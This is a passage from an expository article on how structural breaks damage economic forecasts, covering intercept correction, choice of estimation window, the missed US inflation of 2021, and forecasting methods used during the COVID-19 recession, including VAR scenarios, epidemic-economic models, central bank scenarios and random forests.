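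| Sahm rule | 8 May | 10 weeks after | 4 weeks | Recession under way | 1934, 1947, 1959, 2024 |
| Michaillat's early warning | Early May | About 10 weeks after | About 4 weeks | Recession probably under way | 2023–24 |
| Michaillat's final warning | Early June | 14 weeks after | A few days | Recession certain | 2024 |

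## How a structural break damages forecasts

If a shock changes an average or a relationship that a model estimated from earlier data, the model's forecasts can stay wrong long after the shock has passed, even if forecasters have recognised the recession. A shift in a variable's average level harms forecasts far more than most other changes do, and the usual corrections help only if the shift lasts.

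### The parts of a forecast error

An autoregression is a model in which a variable depends on its own past. The simplest version is

$$y_t=\mu+\rho\,(y_{t-1}-\mu)+\varepsilon_t,$$

where $\mu$ is the long-run average, the slope $\rho$ is the share of last month's deviation from the average that carries over to this month, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a new shock with variance $s^2$. Suppose that after month $T$ the average becomes $\mu^*$ and the slope becomes $\rho^*$. A forecaster who goes on using the old estimates $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\rho$ makes the error

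$$y_{T+1}-\hat y_{T+1}=\underbrace{(1-\rho)(\mu^*-\mu)}_{\text{shifted mean}}+\underbrace{(\rho^*-\rho)(y_T-\mu^*)}_{\text{changed slope}}+\underbrace{(1-\hat\rho)(\mu-\hat\mu)+(\rho-\hat\rho)(y_T-\mu)}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{\varepsilon_{T+1}}_{\text{new shock}}.$$

Michael Clements and David Hendry developed this kind of decomposition in the 1990s. *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2024) extended it to breaks that happen some time before the forecast.

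The new shock is unavoidable and averages zero. Estimation error is usually small if the sample is long. The break adds the other two parts, which behave very differently.

Suppose a variable has an average of 2, a slope of 0.5 and shocks with a variance of 1. If the average jumps to 6, the shifted-mean part of the forecast error is $(1-0.5)(6-2)=2$. Every month the forecast is too low by 2 on average, because the model keeps forecasting a return towards 2 while the variable moves towards 6. This error doesn't shrink with time, so the forecasts stay too low on average until the forecaster changes the model. The average squared error rises from 1 to 5.

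Now suppose the average stays at 2 while the slope rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The part of the forecast error due to the changed slope is $0.3\,(y_T-2)$, which is positive when the variable is above its average and negative when it is below. These errors cancel over time, and the average squared error rises only from 1 to 1.25.

A slope change is this mild only if the average stays the same, and Castle and colleagues point out that changing the slope can also move the average. With an intercept, the model is $y_t=\gamma+\rho y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$, and its average is $\gamma/(1-\rho)$. In the example $\gamma=1$, so if the intercept stays the same, raising the slope from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the average from 2 to 5. The first forecast is too low by 0.6, and the error grows to 1.5 as the variable rises toward its new average.

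*An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) shows that a model which omits relevant variables forecasts less precisely, but its errors still average zero as long as the averages in the economy do not move. The model in the example, by contrast, was exactly right before the break and still failed. *A General Forecast-error Taxonomy* (Hendry, 2000) also concludes, without assuming a particular model, that shifts in averages and trends are a major cause of systematic forecast failure and that other sources of error seem to matter less.

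Forecasts of British productivity are a well-known case of repeated errors in the same direction. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's official forecaster, kept predicting that productivity growth would return to its pre-2008 rate long after it had slowed. The Economics Observatory plots these forecasts as a "hedgehog graph", in which each forecast is a spine rising from a much flatter line of actual productivity.

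### Intercept correction and differencing

An intercept correction adds a number to a model's forecast, usually the model's latest error. In the example, where the average jumps from 2 to 6, it works as follows (leaving out the random shocks):

| Month after the shift | Outcome | Old model | Error | Corrected forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
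| 3 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 5.75 | 3.75 | 2 | 5.75 | 0 |

The correction cannot help in the first month, when there is no error to learn from yet. After that it removes the bias completely.

Differencing the model gives the same forecasts. The forecaster keeps the estimated slope but uses it to predict the change in the variable instead of its level:

$$\tilde y_{t}=y_{t-1}+\hat\rho\,(y_{t-1}-y_{t-2}).$$

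The old average $\mu$ has dropped out, so the forecast no longer reverts to it. Adding last month's error to the original forecast gives the same expression, as Castle and colleagues show for a wider class of models.

The cost of the repair is extra noise. Last month's error contains last month's shock as well as the bias, so the corrected forecast has an error of $\varepsilon_t-\varepsilon_{t-1}$, whose variance is $2s^2$. After the shift, the average squared error falls from 5 to 2. If there had been no shift, the correction would have doubled it from 1 to 2. The correction therefore pays only if

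$$(1-\rho)^2(\mu^*-\mu)^2>s^2,$$

which in the example means a shift of more than 2.

Averaging several recent forecast errors reduces the noise but slows the correction. With four errors, the mean squared error eventually falls to 1.25, but one month after the shift it is 3.5, because three of the four errors date from before the shift. From the third month on, using four errors is more accurate than using one.

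Forecasts of British output and unemployment after the financial crisis show both the benefit and the drawback. Castle and colleagues used simple autoregressions and vector autoregressions (VARs), in which each of several variables depends on past values of all of them. All forecasts were one period ahead, and the models for output used data up to 2007.

| Forecast | Average error, in points | Root mean squared error |
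|---|---|---|
| Annual output growth, 2008–11: autoregression | −1.13 | 1.65 |
| The same with intercept correction | −0.10 | 0.98 |
| Annual output growth, 2008–11: VAR | −1.21 | 2.04 |
| The same after differencing | −0.02 | 1.14 |
| Unemployment rate, 2009–14: VAR | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| The same after differencing | −0.24 | 1.10 |

Forecasts of output growth were more than a percentage point too high on average, and either correction removed nearly all of the bias. Unemployment did not shift this way relative to the model, and differencing made its forecasts worse, though this result covers only six annual observations. The output results use data published in July 2011, so a forecaster working in 2008 would have had to make the corrections with rougher data.

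Correcting forecasts by carrying the latest error forward adds noise, which becomes a bigger problem further ahead. *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change* (Clements and Hendry, 1996) forecasts British wages, prices and unemployment from 1980 to 1993 with a model estimated on data up to 1979. The long-run relation between wages and prices appears to have changed in the 1980s, and the model's wage forecasts for three years ahead were about 9 percent too high. Carrying the latest error forward at every step cut that bias to about 3 percent but raised the standard deviation of the errors from 4 to 12 percent. The typical error, which combines bias and spread, grew from roughly 10 to 13 percent. Using the average of the last four errors instead gave a typical error of 9 percent, only slightly better than no correction. Both corrections clearly improved forecasts one quarter ahead.

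A forecaster can also check whether past errors resemble each other. In simulations, *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) finds that correcting an average of two forecasts by its past error improves accuracy when the individual forecasts' errors are persistent enough. A location shift would produce such persistent errors.

### When the event was a one-off

An intercept correction assumes that whatever caused the latest error will continue. Suppose the variable in the example comes in at 4 when the model forecast 2. The average may have shifted to 6, or this may be a one-month outlier, after which the variable goes straight back to 2. The forecaster now has to predict the next three months:

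| Month | Outcome after a shift | Outcome after an outlier | Uncorrected forecast | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 5.75 | 2 | 2.25 | 5.75 |

The corrected forecast is perfect after a shift, but after an outlier it is too high by 3 and gets worse. The uncorrected forecast is off by 1 after an outlier and improves every month.

For month 2, let $p$ be the probability that the average has shifted. The expected squared error, ignoring new shocks, is $9(1-p)$ with the full correction and $4p+(1-p)$ without it, so the full correction is better only if $p$ is above two-thirds. A partial correction, with a forecast of $2+3p$, is better than either. This forecast is 3.5 when the two explanations are equally likely.

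A forecaster cannot estimate $p$ from a single month of data. Castle and colleagues note that a break in the latest observation looks the same as a measurement error but requires the opposite adjustment. The forecaster should add the latest forecast error to the forecast after a break, but disregard the reading if it is a measurement error that statisticians will later correct.

US output growth in 2020 was mostly an outlier, so adding the second-quarter forecast error to the third-quarter forecast would have implied another collapse just as output rebounded. Knowing why output had fallen, and that businesses were reopening, was more useful to forecasters than a mechanical correction of this kind.

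### How much old data to use

A forecaster can re-estimate the model using only data from after the break, instead of correcting the forecast. This removes the bias but leaves fewer observations, so the estimates are less precise.

The choice is easiest to see for a variable that varies around its average with noise of variance $s^2$ and no carry-over from month to month. There are $T_1$ observations from before a shift of size $d$ and $T_2$ from after it. If the forecast is the average of the new observations only, the expected squared error is

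$$s^2\left(1+\frac{1}{T_2}\right).$$

Averaging all the observations reduces the noise but pulls the forecast towards the old mean:

$$s^2\left(1+\frac{1}{T_1+T_2}\right)+d^2\left(\frac{T_1}{T_1+T_2}\right)^2.$$

The second expression is smaller only if

$$d^2<s^2\left(\frac{1}{T_1}+\frac{1}{T_2}\right).$$

With $s=1$, $T_1=5$ and $T_2=10$, the right-hand side is 0.3. Adding the five old observations helps if the shift is 0.5, since $0.25<0.3$, but not if it is 1.

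The right-hand side is also the variance of the estimated shift, which is the difference between the new average and the old one. Old data therefore help only when the true shift is smaller than the standard error of its estimate. A conventional test detects a break only when the estimate is at least about two standard errors from zero. When the true shift is between one and two standard errors, dropping the old data would be better, but the test will miss the break more often than not.

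The forecaster can also keep some of the old observations or give them less weight. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, derive the best weights for a shift of known size and date. Each new observation should count

$$1+T_1\frac{d^2}{s^2}$$

times as much as an old one. With five old observations, that is 2.25 times as much for a shift of 0.5 and six times for a shift of 1. Their formulas give these expected squared errors for the example:

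| Data used | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 new observations | 1.100 | 1.100 |
| All 15, equally weighted | 1.094 | 1.178 |
| Best number of old observations, equally weighted | 1.090 (three old) | 1.099 (one old) |
| All 15 with the best weights | 1.082 | 1.092 |

The differences are small because the next month's shock contributes 1 to every figure. They are much larger when old observations far outnumber new ones. With 90 observations before a shift of 1 and 10 after it, weighting all 100 equally gives 1.82, while using only the new ones gives 1.10. The best weights improve on 1.10 by less than 0.01.

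When a series has more than one break, the best forecast can give the most weight to the oldest observations, even more than to those since the last break. In an example from Pesaran and colleagues, the average was lower in the first period than after the last break and higher in the second, so the oldest observations offset the bias from the middle ones.

*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) extends the argument to regressions with several predictors. Data from before the break are more useful when the break is small, when there are few observations after it and when the noise has increased since. The proofs require predictors that are unrelated to past and future shocks, which rules out autoregressions. For autoregressions, *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* finds that the best estimation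 window also depends on whether the break made the variable more or less persistent.

Forecasters don't know the size of a break in practice, and Pesaran and Timmermann found that having to estimate it can erase the gain from including pre-break data. When they used estimated values to balance bias against noise, the forecasts were generally slightly worse than those from post-break data alone. Choosing the starting date of the data by cross-validation on the last part of the sample did well when the break was large. For small breaks, averaging forecasts from many different starting dates, without testing for a break, was often best.

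Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, show that averaging forecasts from different estimation windows can help much more after a break than it hurts without one. With 100 observations and noise of variance 1, averaging raises the expected squared error by only 0.009 if there was no break. If the mean shifted by 1 ten observations before the end, averaging lowers the error by 0.337, from 1.82 to about 1.48, while a forecaster who knew the break date could achieve 1.10. Averaging also beat forecasts based on an estimated break date for shifts of up to three-quarters of a standard deviation, but did worse when the shift was a full standard deviation.

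A related method weights the data as if the break were equally likely to have happened at any time. Recent observations get more weight because they are more likely to come from after the break. In a sample of 100, the newest observation gets about 4.6 percent of the weight and the one halfway through gets 0.7 percent. Pesaran and colleagues tested the method by forecasting output from the yield curve in nine industrial countries between 1994 and 2009. It improved on equal weighting more than the other methods tested, and those that first estimated the date of a break did poorly.

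### Why recent breaks are hard to detect

With a long record before the break, the standard error of an estimated shift is roughly $s/\sqrt{T_2}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation and $T_2$ is the number of observations since the break. A shift must be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80 percent chance of being detected at the usual 5 percent significance level. With monthly data, that takes two months for a shift of two standard deviations, eight months for a shift of one, and about 31 months for a shift of half a standard deviation.

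That calculation assumes the forecaster knows which month to test. A forecaster who searches every possible month needs stronger evidence, because some month will look like a break by chance. Persistence makes a break even harder to detect. If 90 percent of a deviation carries over from one month to the next, a shift of 4 in the average adds only 0.4 to each month's error, and the rise looks like a run of ordinary positive shocks. Very large outliers raise the estimated noise and can hide a later shift, which is one reason to give pandemic months less weight.

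In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, standard methods dated late breaks poorly. In samples of 100 with a large break after observation 75, the average estimated date was 62. When the break came in the middle of a sample of 200, the average was off by only one or two observations. *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory* (2024) notes that one test for a change in forecast accuracy loses power when the user does not specify the break date precisely.

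Even a forecaster who dates a break correctly can forecast badly by misjudging what changed. In a 2024 paper, Castle and colleagues estimated an autoregression for monthly British output on data from 2019 and 2020, then forecast January 2021 to June 2022. The model fitted the lockdown months very badly but forecast well. When they added seven variables to capture one-month disturbances and shifts in the average, the model fitted the past to within about 0.2 percent, but its forecasts were much worse.

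They argue that unmodelled shifts push the estimated slope $\hat\rho$ towards 1. At 1, the old average no longer matters, and the model forecasts that next month will resemble this one. The badly fitting model was therefore in effect a model in differences, which protected its forecasts from the outdated average. The added variables removed that protection without capturing changes in the slope. In their simulations and examples, allowing the slope to change at the same dates as the average could improve forecasts markedly.

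### The missed inflation of 2021

US inflation in 2021 surprised most forecasters much more than the recovery in output did. Consumer prices rose at an average annual rate of 6.9 percent over the year's twelve months. *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) reports that forecasts in the main survey of professional forecasters averaged 3.9 percent across its four rounds, while the Congressional Budget Office's two projections averaged 2.7 percent. These forecasts were for the current year, and forecasters could revise them as the figures came in.

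To find out what went wrong, Stevanović made forecasts for all of 2021 using only data up to December 2020. The basic model is an autoregression that also includes the previous month's shock. The last column below shows the average size of the monthly error, calculated from the monthly forecasts.

| Method | Forecast for 2021, percent | Average monthly error, points |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model, 1960–2020 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
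| Model that switches between low and high inflation | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Model with gradually changing coefficients | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| Average of five machine-learning methods | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Basic model plus its errors from 1978–79 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Basic model plus average errors from 1973–80 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Basic model re-estimated on 1973–80 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| Basic model, months weighted by similar oil-price growth | 7.8 | 1.9 |

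The basic model's forecasts were too low in ten of the twelve months, the pattern that a location shift produces. Its coefficients imply a long-run average inflation rate of about 3.5 percent, and it kept forecasting a return to that level. Re-estimated on data from 1973 to 1980, the same equation implies an average of about 8.3 percent. The machine-learning methods had about 128 economic series as inputs, but most of their training data also came from decades of low and stable inflation.

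Break tests could not have helped in December 2020, because the shift had not yet appeared in the data. The model with changing coefficients did even worse than the basic one because it adapted to the low inflation of 2020. New data improved the forecasts only slowly. When Stevanović re-estimated the basic model every month, its forecasts for the rest of the year never rose much above 5 percent, even in September.

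The successful methods used information from an earlier episode. Stevanović chose the 1970s because that decade also combined supply disruptions, rising energy prices and loose monetary policy. Adding the 1978–79 errors is an intercept correction that uses errors from four decades earlier instead of the latest ones. Weighting months by oil-price growth makes the choice of period depend less on judgement, although the forecaster still has to decide that oil prices are the right measure of similarity.

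The near-perfect forecast of 6.8 percent was partly luck. The forecast for October was 4.7 percent and the outcome was 11.5 percent, but errors in the opposite direction in months such as August offset much of that gap. The results also depend on the dates used to re-estimate the model. Of 56 alternative windows, 34 gave forecasts between 5.5 and 8.5 percent. In another test, on the inflation surge of 1979, the method's forecast was within half a percentage point of the outcome.

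People who remembered the 1970s made a similar adjustment on their own. In February 2021 the median American over 60 expected 4 percent inflation over the next year, against 3 percent for those under 40, and by the middle of the year the gap was nearly 2 points. Age groups differ in other ways, so Stevanović also asked two large language models to forecast as an economist who had worked through the 1970s and as one who started in the mid-2000s. The more experienced economist's forecasts were higher, and the gap narrowed in versions of the test that supplied later data. The models' training data almost certainly included the inflation of 2021, so only the gap between the two roles is informative, and only if that data affected both roles equally.

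It is harder to know in advance that the 1970s are the right comparison. Stevanović reports that the choice was not made purely in hindsight, because the same approach produced inflation forecasts in May 2021 that were far above others at the time. But several months of high inflation had already been reported by then. Part of the case for choosing the 1970s in December 2020 also relies on the New York Fed's index of supply-chain pressure, which the bank did not publish until January 2022. Stevanović also cites research that found that demand was the main driver of the inflation surge, so the forecast could be right even if the analogy with a supply shock was only partly correct.

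Inflation surged in both 1979 and 2021, so forecasting those years correctly is little evidence that a method avoids false alarms. Oil prices rose by about 80 percent during 2009 and monetary policy was extremely loose, yet US consumer prices rose by only about 1.5 percent in 2010. A forecaster who had applied the lessons of the 1970s in 2009 would have wrongly predicted high inflation.

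## Forecasting while the shock is under way

By the end of March 2020 forecasters knew that a severe downturn had begun, but not how deep it would be or how long it would last. The closest precedent was the influenza pandemic of 1918–19, which came before statisticians collected most of the series that forecasters now use. Forecasters could not yet re-estimate their models on data from after the break, because hardly any existed. They could instead base their forecasts on an earlier crisis of another kind, assume a course for the epidemic and work out its economic effects, or try models flexible enough to cope with extreme figures.

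### Borrowing the errors of 2008–09

Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanovic (2020), in *Forecasting the COVID-19 Recession and Recovery*, drew on the experience of the financial crisis. They made their forecasts as if it were the end of April 2020, just before the first official figure for US first-quarter output. Monthly indicators were available up to March. Industrial production, for example, had fallen 0.5 percent in January, risen 0.5 percent in February and fallen 5.6 percent in March.

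Their models, known as MIDAS (mixed-data sampling) models, explain a quarterly variable with monthly ones. In the simplest version, output growth in quarter $t$ depends on a weighted sum of one indicator,

$$\hat y_t=\beta\sum_{j=0}^{12} b_j\,x_{t,j},\qquad b_j=\frac{e^{\theta_1 j+\theta_2 j^2}}{\sum_{k=0}^{12}e^{\theta_1 k+\theta_2 k^2}},$$

where $x_{t,j}$ is the indicator $j$ months before the newest reading. The formula for the weights $b_j$ lets two numbers, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, determine all thirteen weights, which saves data.

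Even with the March figures, the models' nowcasts for the first quarter were too optimistic. Foroni and colleagues tried several remedies. They averaged the forecasts of many models, and they added past errors to the equations as predictors. They also re-estimated the models only on the financial crisis and the recovery from it, the period they considered most similar to the pandemic. The last remedy was an intercept correction with old errors:

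$$\tilde y_{h}=\hat y_{h}+e_{h}^{\text{crisis}}.$$

Here $\hat y_h$ is the model's forecast for $h$ quarters after the start of 2020, and $e_h^{\text{crisis}}$ is the error the same model made at the corresponding stage of the financial crisis.

This last remedy worked best. It brought the nowcasts for the first quarter closer to the actual figure and made forecasts based on different indicators much more alike. Results for the other G7 countries were similar. The correction was not always necessary, though. For US business investment, the average nowcast based on industrial production was almost exactly right without it.

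The adjusted forecasts also implied a much slower recovery and lasting damage to trend growth, and neither happened. US output regained its pre-pandemic level in the first half of 2021, little more than a year after the peak, whereas the same recovery took about three years after 2007. After 2008 the models had repeatedly predicted too quick a recovery. Adding those errors to the forecasts for 2020–22 assumed that they would recur, so the adjusted forecasts were almost bound to show a slow recovery.

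Foroni and colleagues knew that the two recessions had different causes. VoxEU's *Forecasting Covid-19 recession and recovery* defends the comparison because uncertainty was high in both and interest rates were again near zero, which would make further stimulus less effective. It adds that the approach had worked "at least for 2020Q1", the only quarter for which the forecast could be checked. A good result for one quarter of decline was weak support for a forecast of the recovery. After 2008, households had to pay down debts and banks had to absorb losses. In 2020, by contrast, many closed businesses could reopen once restrictions ended, and governments had replaced much of the lost income.

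A forecaster could reach the same pessimistic outlook without choosing a precedent. During the pandemic, Schorfheide and Song published forecasts from a standard VAR that combines monthly and quarterly data. Their July 2020 outlook was quite pessimistic because output and employment had recovered slowly after past falls in the data used to estimate the model. The model did badly in the second quarter of 2020, but Schorfheide and Song found its later forecasts as good as those in the main survey of professional forecasters.

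### Assuming a path for the epidemic

Primiceri and Tambalotti (2020), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting in the Time of COVID-19*, distinguished between what forecasters could learn from past data and what they had to assume. They used a monthly VAR of US employment, unemployment, consumption, industrial production and two price indexes, estimated on data from December 1988 to February 2020. They built an artificial Covid shock out of ordinary shocks.

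In their example, a typical fall in demand raises unemployment by 5 and lowers inflation by 1, while a typical supply disruption raises both by 1. If unemployment rises by 11 and inflation falls by 1, two demand shocks and one supply shock account for both changes, since $2\times5+1=11$ and $2\times(-1)+1=-1$. The VAR has already estimated how the economy responds to each type of shock over the following months, so it can forecast their combined effect.

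The projection depends on three assumptions. In slightly simplified notation, the effect of the virus $h$ months after March 2020 is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{h}\Theta_i\,s_{h-i}.$$

The list $s_j$ contains the disturbances to the six variables $j$ months after March, and $\Theta_i$ describes how a disturbance affects all six variables $i$ months later. Primiceri and Tambalotti first assume that the virus accounts for all of the model's forecast errors in March and April, which gives $s_0$ and $s_1$. This is reasonable because other shocks in those months were tiny by comparison. They then assume that the disturbances spread through the economy as ordinary ones do, so they estimate $\Theta_i$ from past data. They cannot get the disturbances from May onwards from the data, so for these they assume a path for the epidemic.

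Without the third assumption, the model would have predicted a Great Depression or worse, because ordinary recessions deepen for months after they begin. Primiceri and Tambalotti therefore specified how intense the epidemic would be in each month compared with April. The baseline is

$$f_j=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,j-5.5}},$$

with $j=2$ for May 2020. The pessimistic scenario adds a second wave, $e^{-(j-11)^2/4}$, which peaks in February 2021. These are the resulting intensities:

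| Scenario | May 2020 | July | September | December | February 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Baseline | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Pessimistic | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The intensities cannot go straight into the projection, because the VAR already includes the usual persistence of shocks. In a one-variable case where a fraction $\rho$ of an ordinary disturbance survives each month, the correction is $s_j=f_j-\rho f_{j-1}$. With $\rho=0.9$ for illustration, the baseline gives $0.38-0.9\times0.62=-0.18$ for September. The negative sign means a push in the opposite direction to the original shock, so an epidemic that fades faster than an ordinary recession enters the projection as a series of favorable shocks.

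Even in their optimistic scenario, Primiceri and Tambalotti projected that employment would keep falling for a few months while the epidemic retreated, and that consumption would not return to its earlier trend. But US payrolls grew by more than 2 million in May 2020, the first month of the projection, and consumer spending was back near its old trend by the end of 2021.

The epidemic came closest to the pessimistic scenario, with US deaths in January 2021 well above those of April 2020. Yet payrolls fell in only one month that winter, December. The epidemic was worse than in the baseline and the economy did better than in the optimistic case, so the main error was in the assumed link between them. By the winter, firms and households had found ways to work and shop with fewer contacts, and far fewer businesses were closed than in April. The error can be traced to the assumed link because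 Primiceri and Tambalotti stated their assumptions. They had said that this was the value of the exercise and that their forecasts might prove wildly wrong.

A more cautious method assumes only that shocks have become much larger than usual. According to the Richmond Fed (2021), this widened the error bands early in the pandemic, which better reflected how uncertain the forecasts were. The method still assumed that the types of shock and the way they spread were the same as before, even though economists were already discussing a quicker recovery and a different mix of affected industries. Its central forecast therefore still resembled an ordinary recession and missed the rapid fall in unemployment from 14.7 percent in April to 6.7 percent by December.

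### Joining an epidemic to an economy

Instead of assuming a path for the epidemic, a forecaster can model it. The standard epidemic model, SIR, divides people into susceptible, infected and recovered. Economists added the idea that people catch the virus partly through shopping and working, and that they do less of both when the risk is high. If $S_t$ and $I_t$ are the susceptible and infected shares of the population and $a_t$ is social activity relative to normal, new infections are

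$$\pi\,(a_tS_t)(a_tI_t)=\pi\,a_t^2\,S_tI_t,$$

where $\pi$ measures how easily the virus spreads. Activity enters twice because an infection requires two people to meet. Halving everyone's activity therefore cuts infections by three quarters.

This link allows a rough estimate of how much output would fall. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, and each infected person infects $R_0a_t^2$ others, where $R_0$ is the number at normal activity. The epidemic shrinks only if $a_t<1/\sqrt{R_0}$. With an $R_0$ of 2, people must cut risky activity by 29 percent, and with an $R_0$ of 3 by 42 percent. If risky activity made up a quarter of output (again an illustrative number), output would fall by 7 percent in the first case and 11 percent in the second. In March 2020 epidemiologists could not rule out either value of $R_0$, and nobody had measured how much of the economy counted as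 risky.

*The Macroeconomics of Epidemics* (Eichenbaum, Rebelo and Trabandt, 2020) models people who weigh the risk of infection when deciding how much to work and spend. They cut back on their own, so a recession happens even without a lockdown. But they cut back too little because they ignore the risk they pose to others. In the model, the best simple containment policy deepens the recession and saves about half a million American lives.

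Forecasters can use models of this kind to estimate what happens if a vaccine arrives or a government reopens schools, which they cannot do with a VAR. The models also allow behaviour to change with the risk. Primiceri and Tambalotti recommended their own approach as a complement to these models, whose assumptions they considered even stronger than their own. The forecaster has to choose values for contagiousness, fear of infection and government policy, and in the spring of 2020 there were only weeks of data from which to estimate them. The models were mainly useful for comparing policies. When used to forecast output in a given quarter, they replaced much of the uncertainty about the economy with uncertainty about the epidemic.

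### The scenarios of two central banks

Central banks had to publish figures while this was still uncertain. In its *Monetary Policy Report* of May 2020, the Bank of England replaced its usual forecast with a single "illustrative scenario", in which the government lifted restrictions gradually between June and September. In June the European Central Bank published a baseline for the euro area, along with a mild scenario in which governments contained the virus and a severe one with a strong resurgence. The table compares the two banks' figures for output with later official estimates. The last column, calculated from the other two, compares output in 2021 with that in 2019.

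| | Growth in 2020, percent | Growth in 2021, percent | 2021 compared with 2019, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England scenario | −14 | +15 | −1 |
| UK outcome | about −10 | about +8.5 | about −2 |
| ECB mild | −5.9 | +6.8 | +0.5 |
| ECB baseline | −8.7 | +5.2 | −4.0 |
| ECB severe | −12.6 | +3.3 | −9.7 |
| Euro area outcome | about −6 | about +6 | about 0 |

The Bank of England's scenario overestimated both the fall in output and the rebound, and the two errors nearly cancelled out by 2021. It was much further off on unemployment, which it projected would reach 9 percent in the second quarter of 2020. The actual rate stayed near 4 percent that quarter and peaked at just over 5 percent late in the year. The furlough scheme, under which the government paid most of the wages of idle workers, kept more of them on the payroll than the Bank had expected.

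Euro area output was close to the ECB's mild scenario, even though the virus returned strongly in the autumn of 2020 and governments closed shops and restaurants again. As in the United States, a bad epidemic did less economic damage the second time. The ECB had tied its economic scenarios to epidemic ones, and within months the two no longer matched.

The inflation forecasts for 2021 covered too narrow a range, from 0.4 percent in the severe scenario to 1.1 percent in the mild one. Actual inflation averaged 2.6 percent. All three scenarios treated the pandemic chiefly as a fall in demand that would hold prices down, so varying the severity of the epidemic could not produce a case in which demand recovered faster than supply.

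A scenario is a conditional forecast. If scenario $k$ has probability $p_k$ and leads to expected growth $m_k$, the overall expected growth is

$$E[y]=\sum_k p_k\,m_k.$$

Neither bank gave probabilities, so anyone who needed a single number for a budget had to choose the weights. The ECB's scenarios average −9.1 percent for 2020 with equal weights, and −7.8 percent with 60 percent on the mild scenario and 20 percent on each of the others. Leaving out probabilities was defensible in May and June, when they would have been guesses, but it makes the banks' accuracy hard to judge. Readers can check the Bank of England's output figure only after considering whether restrictions followed the path it assumed. They did not, because England locked down again in November.

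The ECB's approach was more useful. Firms and finance ministries could see from its range that falls in GDP of 6 and 13 percent were both worth planning for, whereas many readers took the Bank of England's single scenario as a forecast despite its label.

### Why ordinary trees cannot predict the unprecedented

All the methods so far need a person to supply a precedent or a path. Machine learning might reduce that need, since flexible models can learn that the economy behaves differently in a crisis. But an ordinary regression tree can only forecast the average outcome of a group of similar past months, called a leaf. If leaf $m$ contains $n_m$ past months, the forecast is

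$$\hat y=\frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{t\in m}y_t,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \min_t y_t\le\hat y\le\max_t y_t.$$

A random forest has the same limits.

A macroeconomic random forest can forecast values outside the range of its training data because it fits a small linear regression in each leaf instead of an average. Suppose that hours worked never fell by more than 2 percent in a month in the training data, but fell by 10 percent last month. An ordinary tree predicts a fall of at most 2 percent. If the regression in the leaf for bad months is $\hat y_t=-0.1+0.8\,y_{t-1}$, the new forecast is a fall of 8.1 percent. The tree still determines which regression applies, so falls can be more persistent in recessions than in normal times.

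*Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?* tested both kinds of forest on the UK, using 112 monthly UK series and 19 US ones from 1998 onwards. Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanovic re-estimated every model each month and forecast twelve variables one, two and three months ahead. The table covers one-month-ahead forecasts of six of the variables from January to November 2020. It gives each model's average squared error divided by that of a simple autoregression, so a value below 1 means the model was more accurate than the autoregression. The fourth column shows results for a forest whose leaves contain a regression on the variable's last two values, and the fifth adds two factors that summarise the movements of all the series.

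| Variable | No change | Ridge | Ordinary forest | Forest with own past | Forest with own past and factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices | 0.68 | 1.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Retail prices | 0.67 | 2.86 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 1.16 |
| Housing part of retail prices | 2.16 | 58.87 | 9.84 | 0.75 | 105.58 |
| Consumer credit | 0.99 | 1.41 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 1.13 |
| Mortgage approvals | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
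| Manufacturers' prices | 1.18 | 3.00 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.80 |

The models' worst forecasts were for housing costs. The only recession in the training data was in 2008–09, when housing costs and activity had collapsed together, so most models with many predictors forecast another collapse. The forest with factors could extrapolate, but it extrapolated the wrong relation, so its average squared error was about 100 times the autoregression's, and almost 900 times three months ahead. The forest that used only the variable's own past did well because it did not take the fall in activity into account. It lost this advantage at longer horizons, where its average squared error was 8 times the autoregression's two months ahead and twice the autoregression's three months ahead.

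The ordinary random forest beat the autoregression on the other five variables. It cannot forecast values outside a variable's past range, but this does no harm when the variable stays within that range, and it can prevent absurd forecasts. Assuming no change worked as well as the forest, or nearly as well, for consumer prices, retail prices and mortgage approvals, so machine learning contributed little to the gains on those three.

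The strongest evidence for including a linear part comes from hours worked. The four forests with a linear part were the only models to beat the autoregression one month ahead, with ratios between 0.69 and 0.78, while the other nonlinear methods ranged from 1.05 to 1.5. The paper prints identical figures for all of 2011–2020, so one set must be a mistake, but the very large errors of 2020 dominate the longer period anyway. A neural network can also extrapolate, but it missed the fall in hours almost completely. Over 2008–2020, all four forests with a linear part did worse than the autoregression three months ahead.

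Employment, by contrast, hardly fell, thanks to the furlough scheme, so a good forecast had to react less to the shock. A linear model that had been among the best before the pandemic predicted a huge fall. The forest with factors responded much more moderately and was the most accurate one month ahead. At longer horizons, an ordinary random forest that used moving averages of the data did better.

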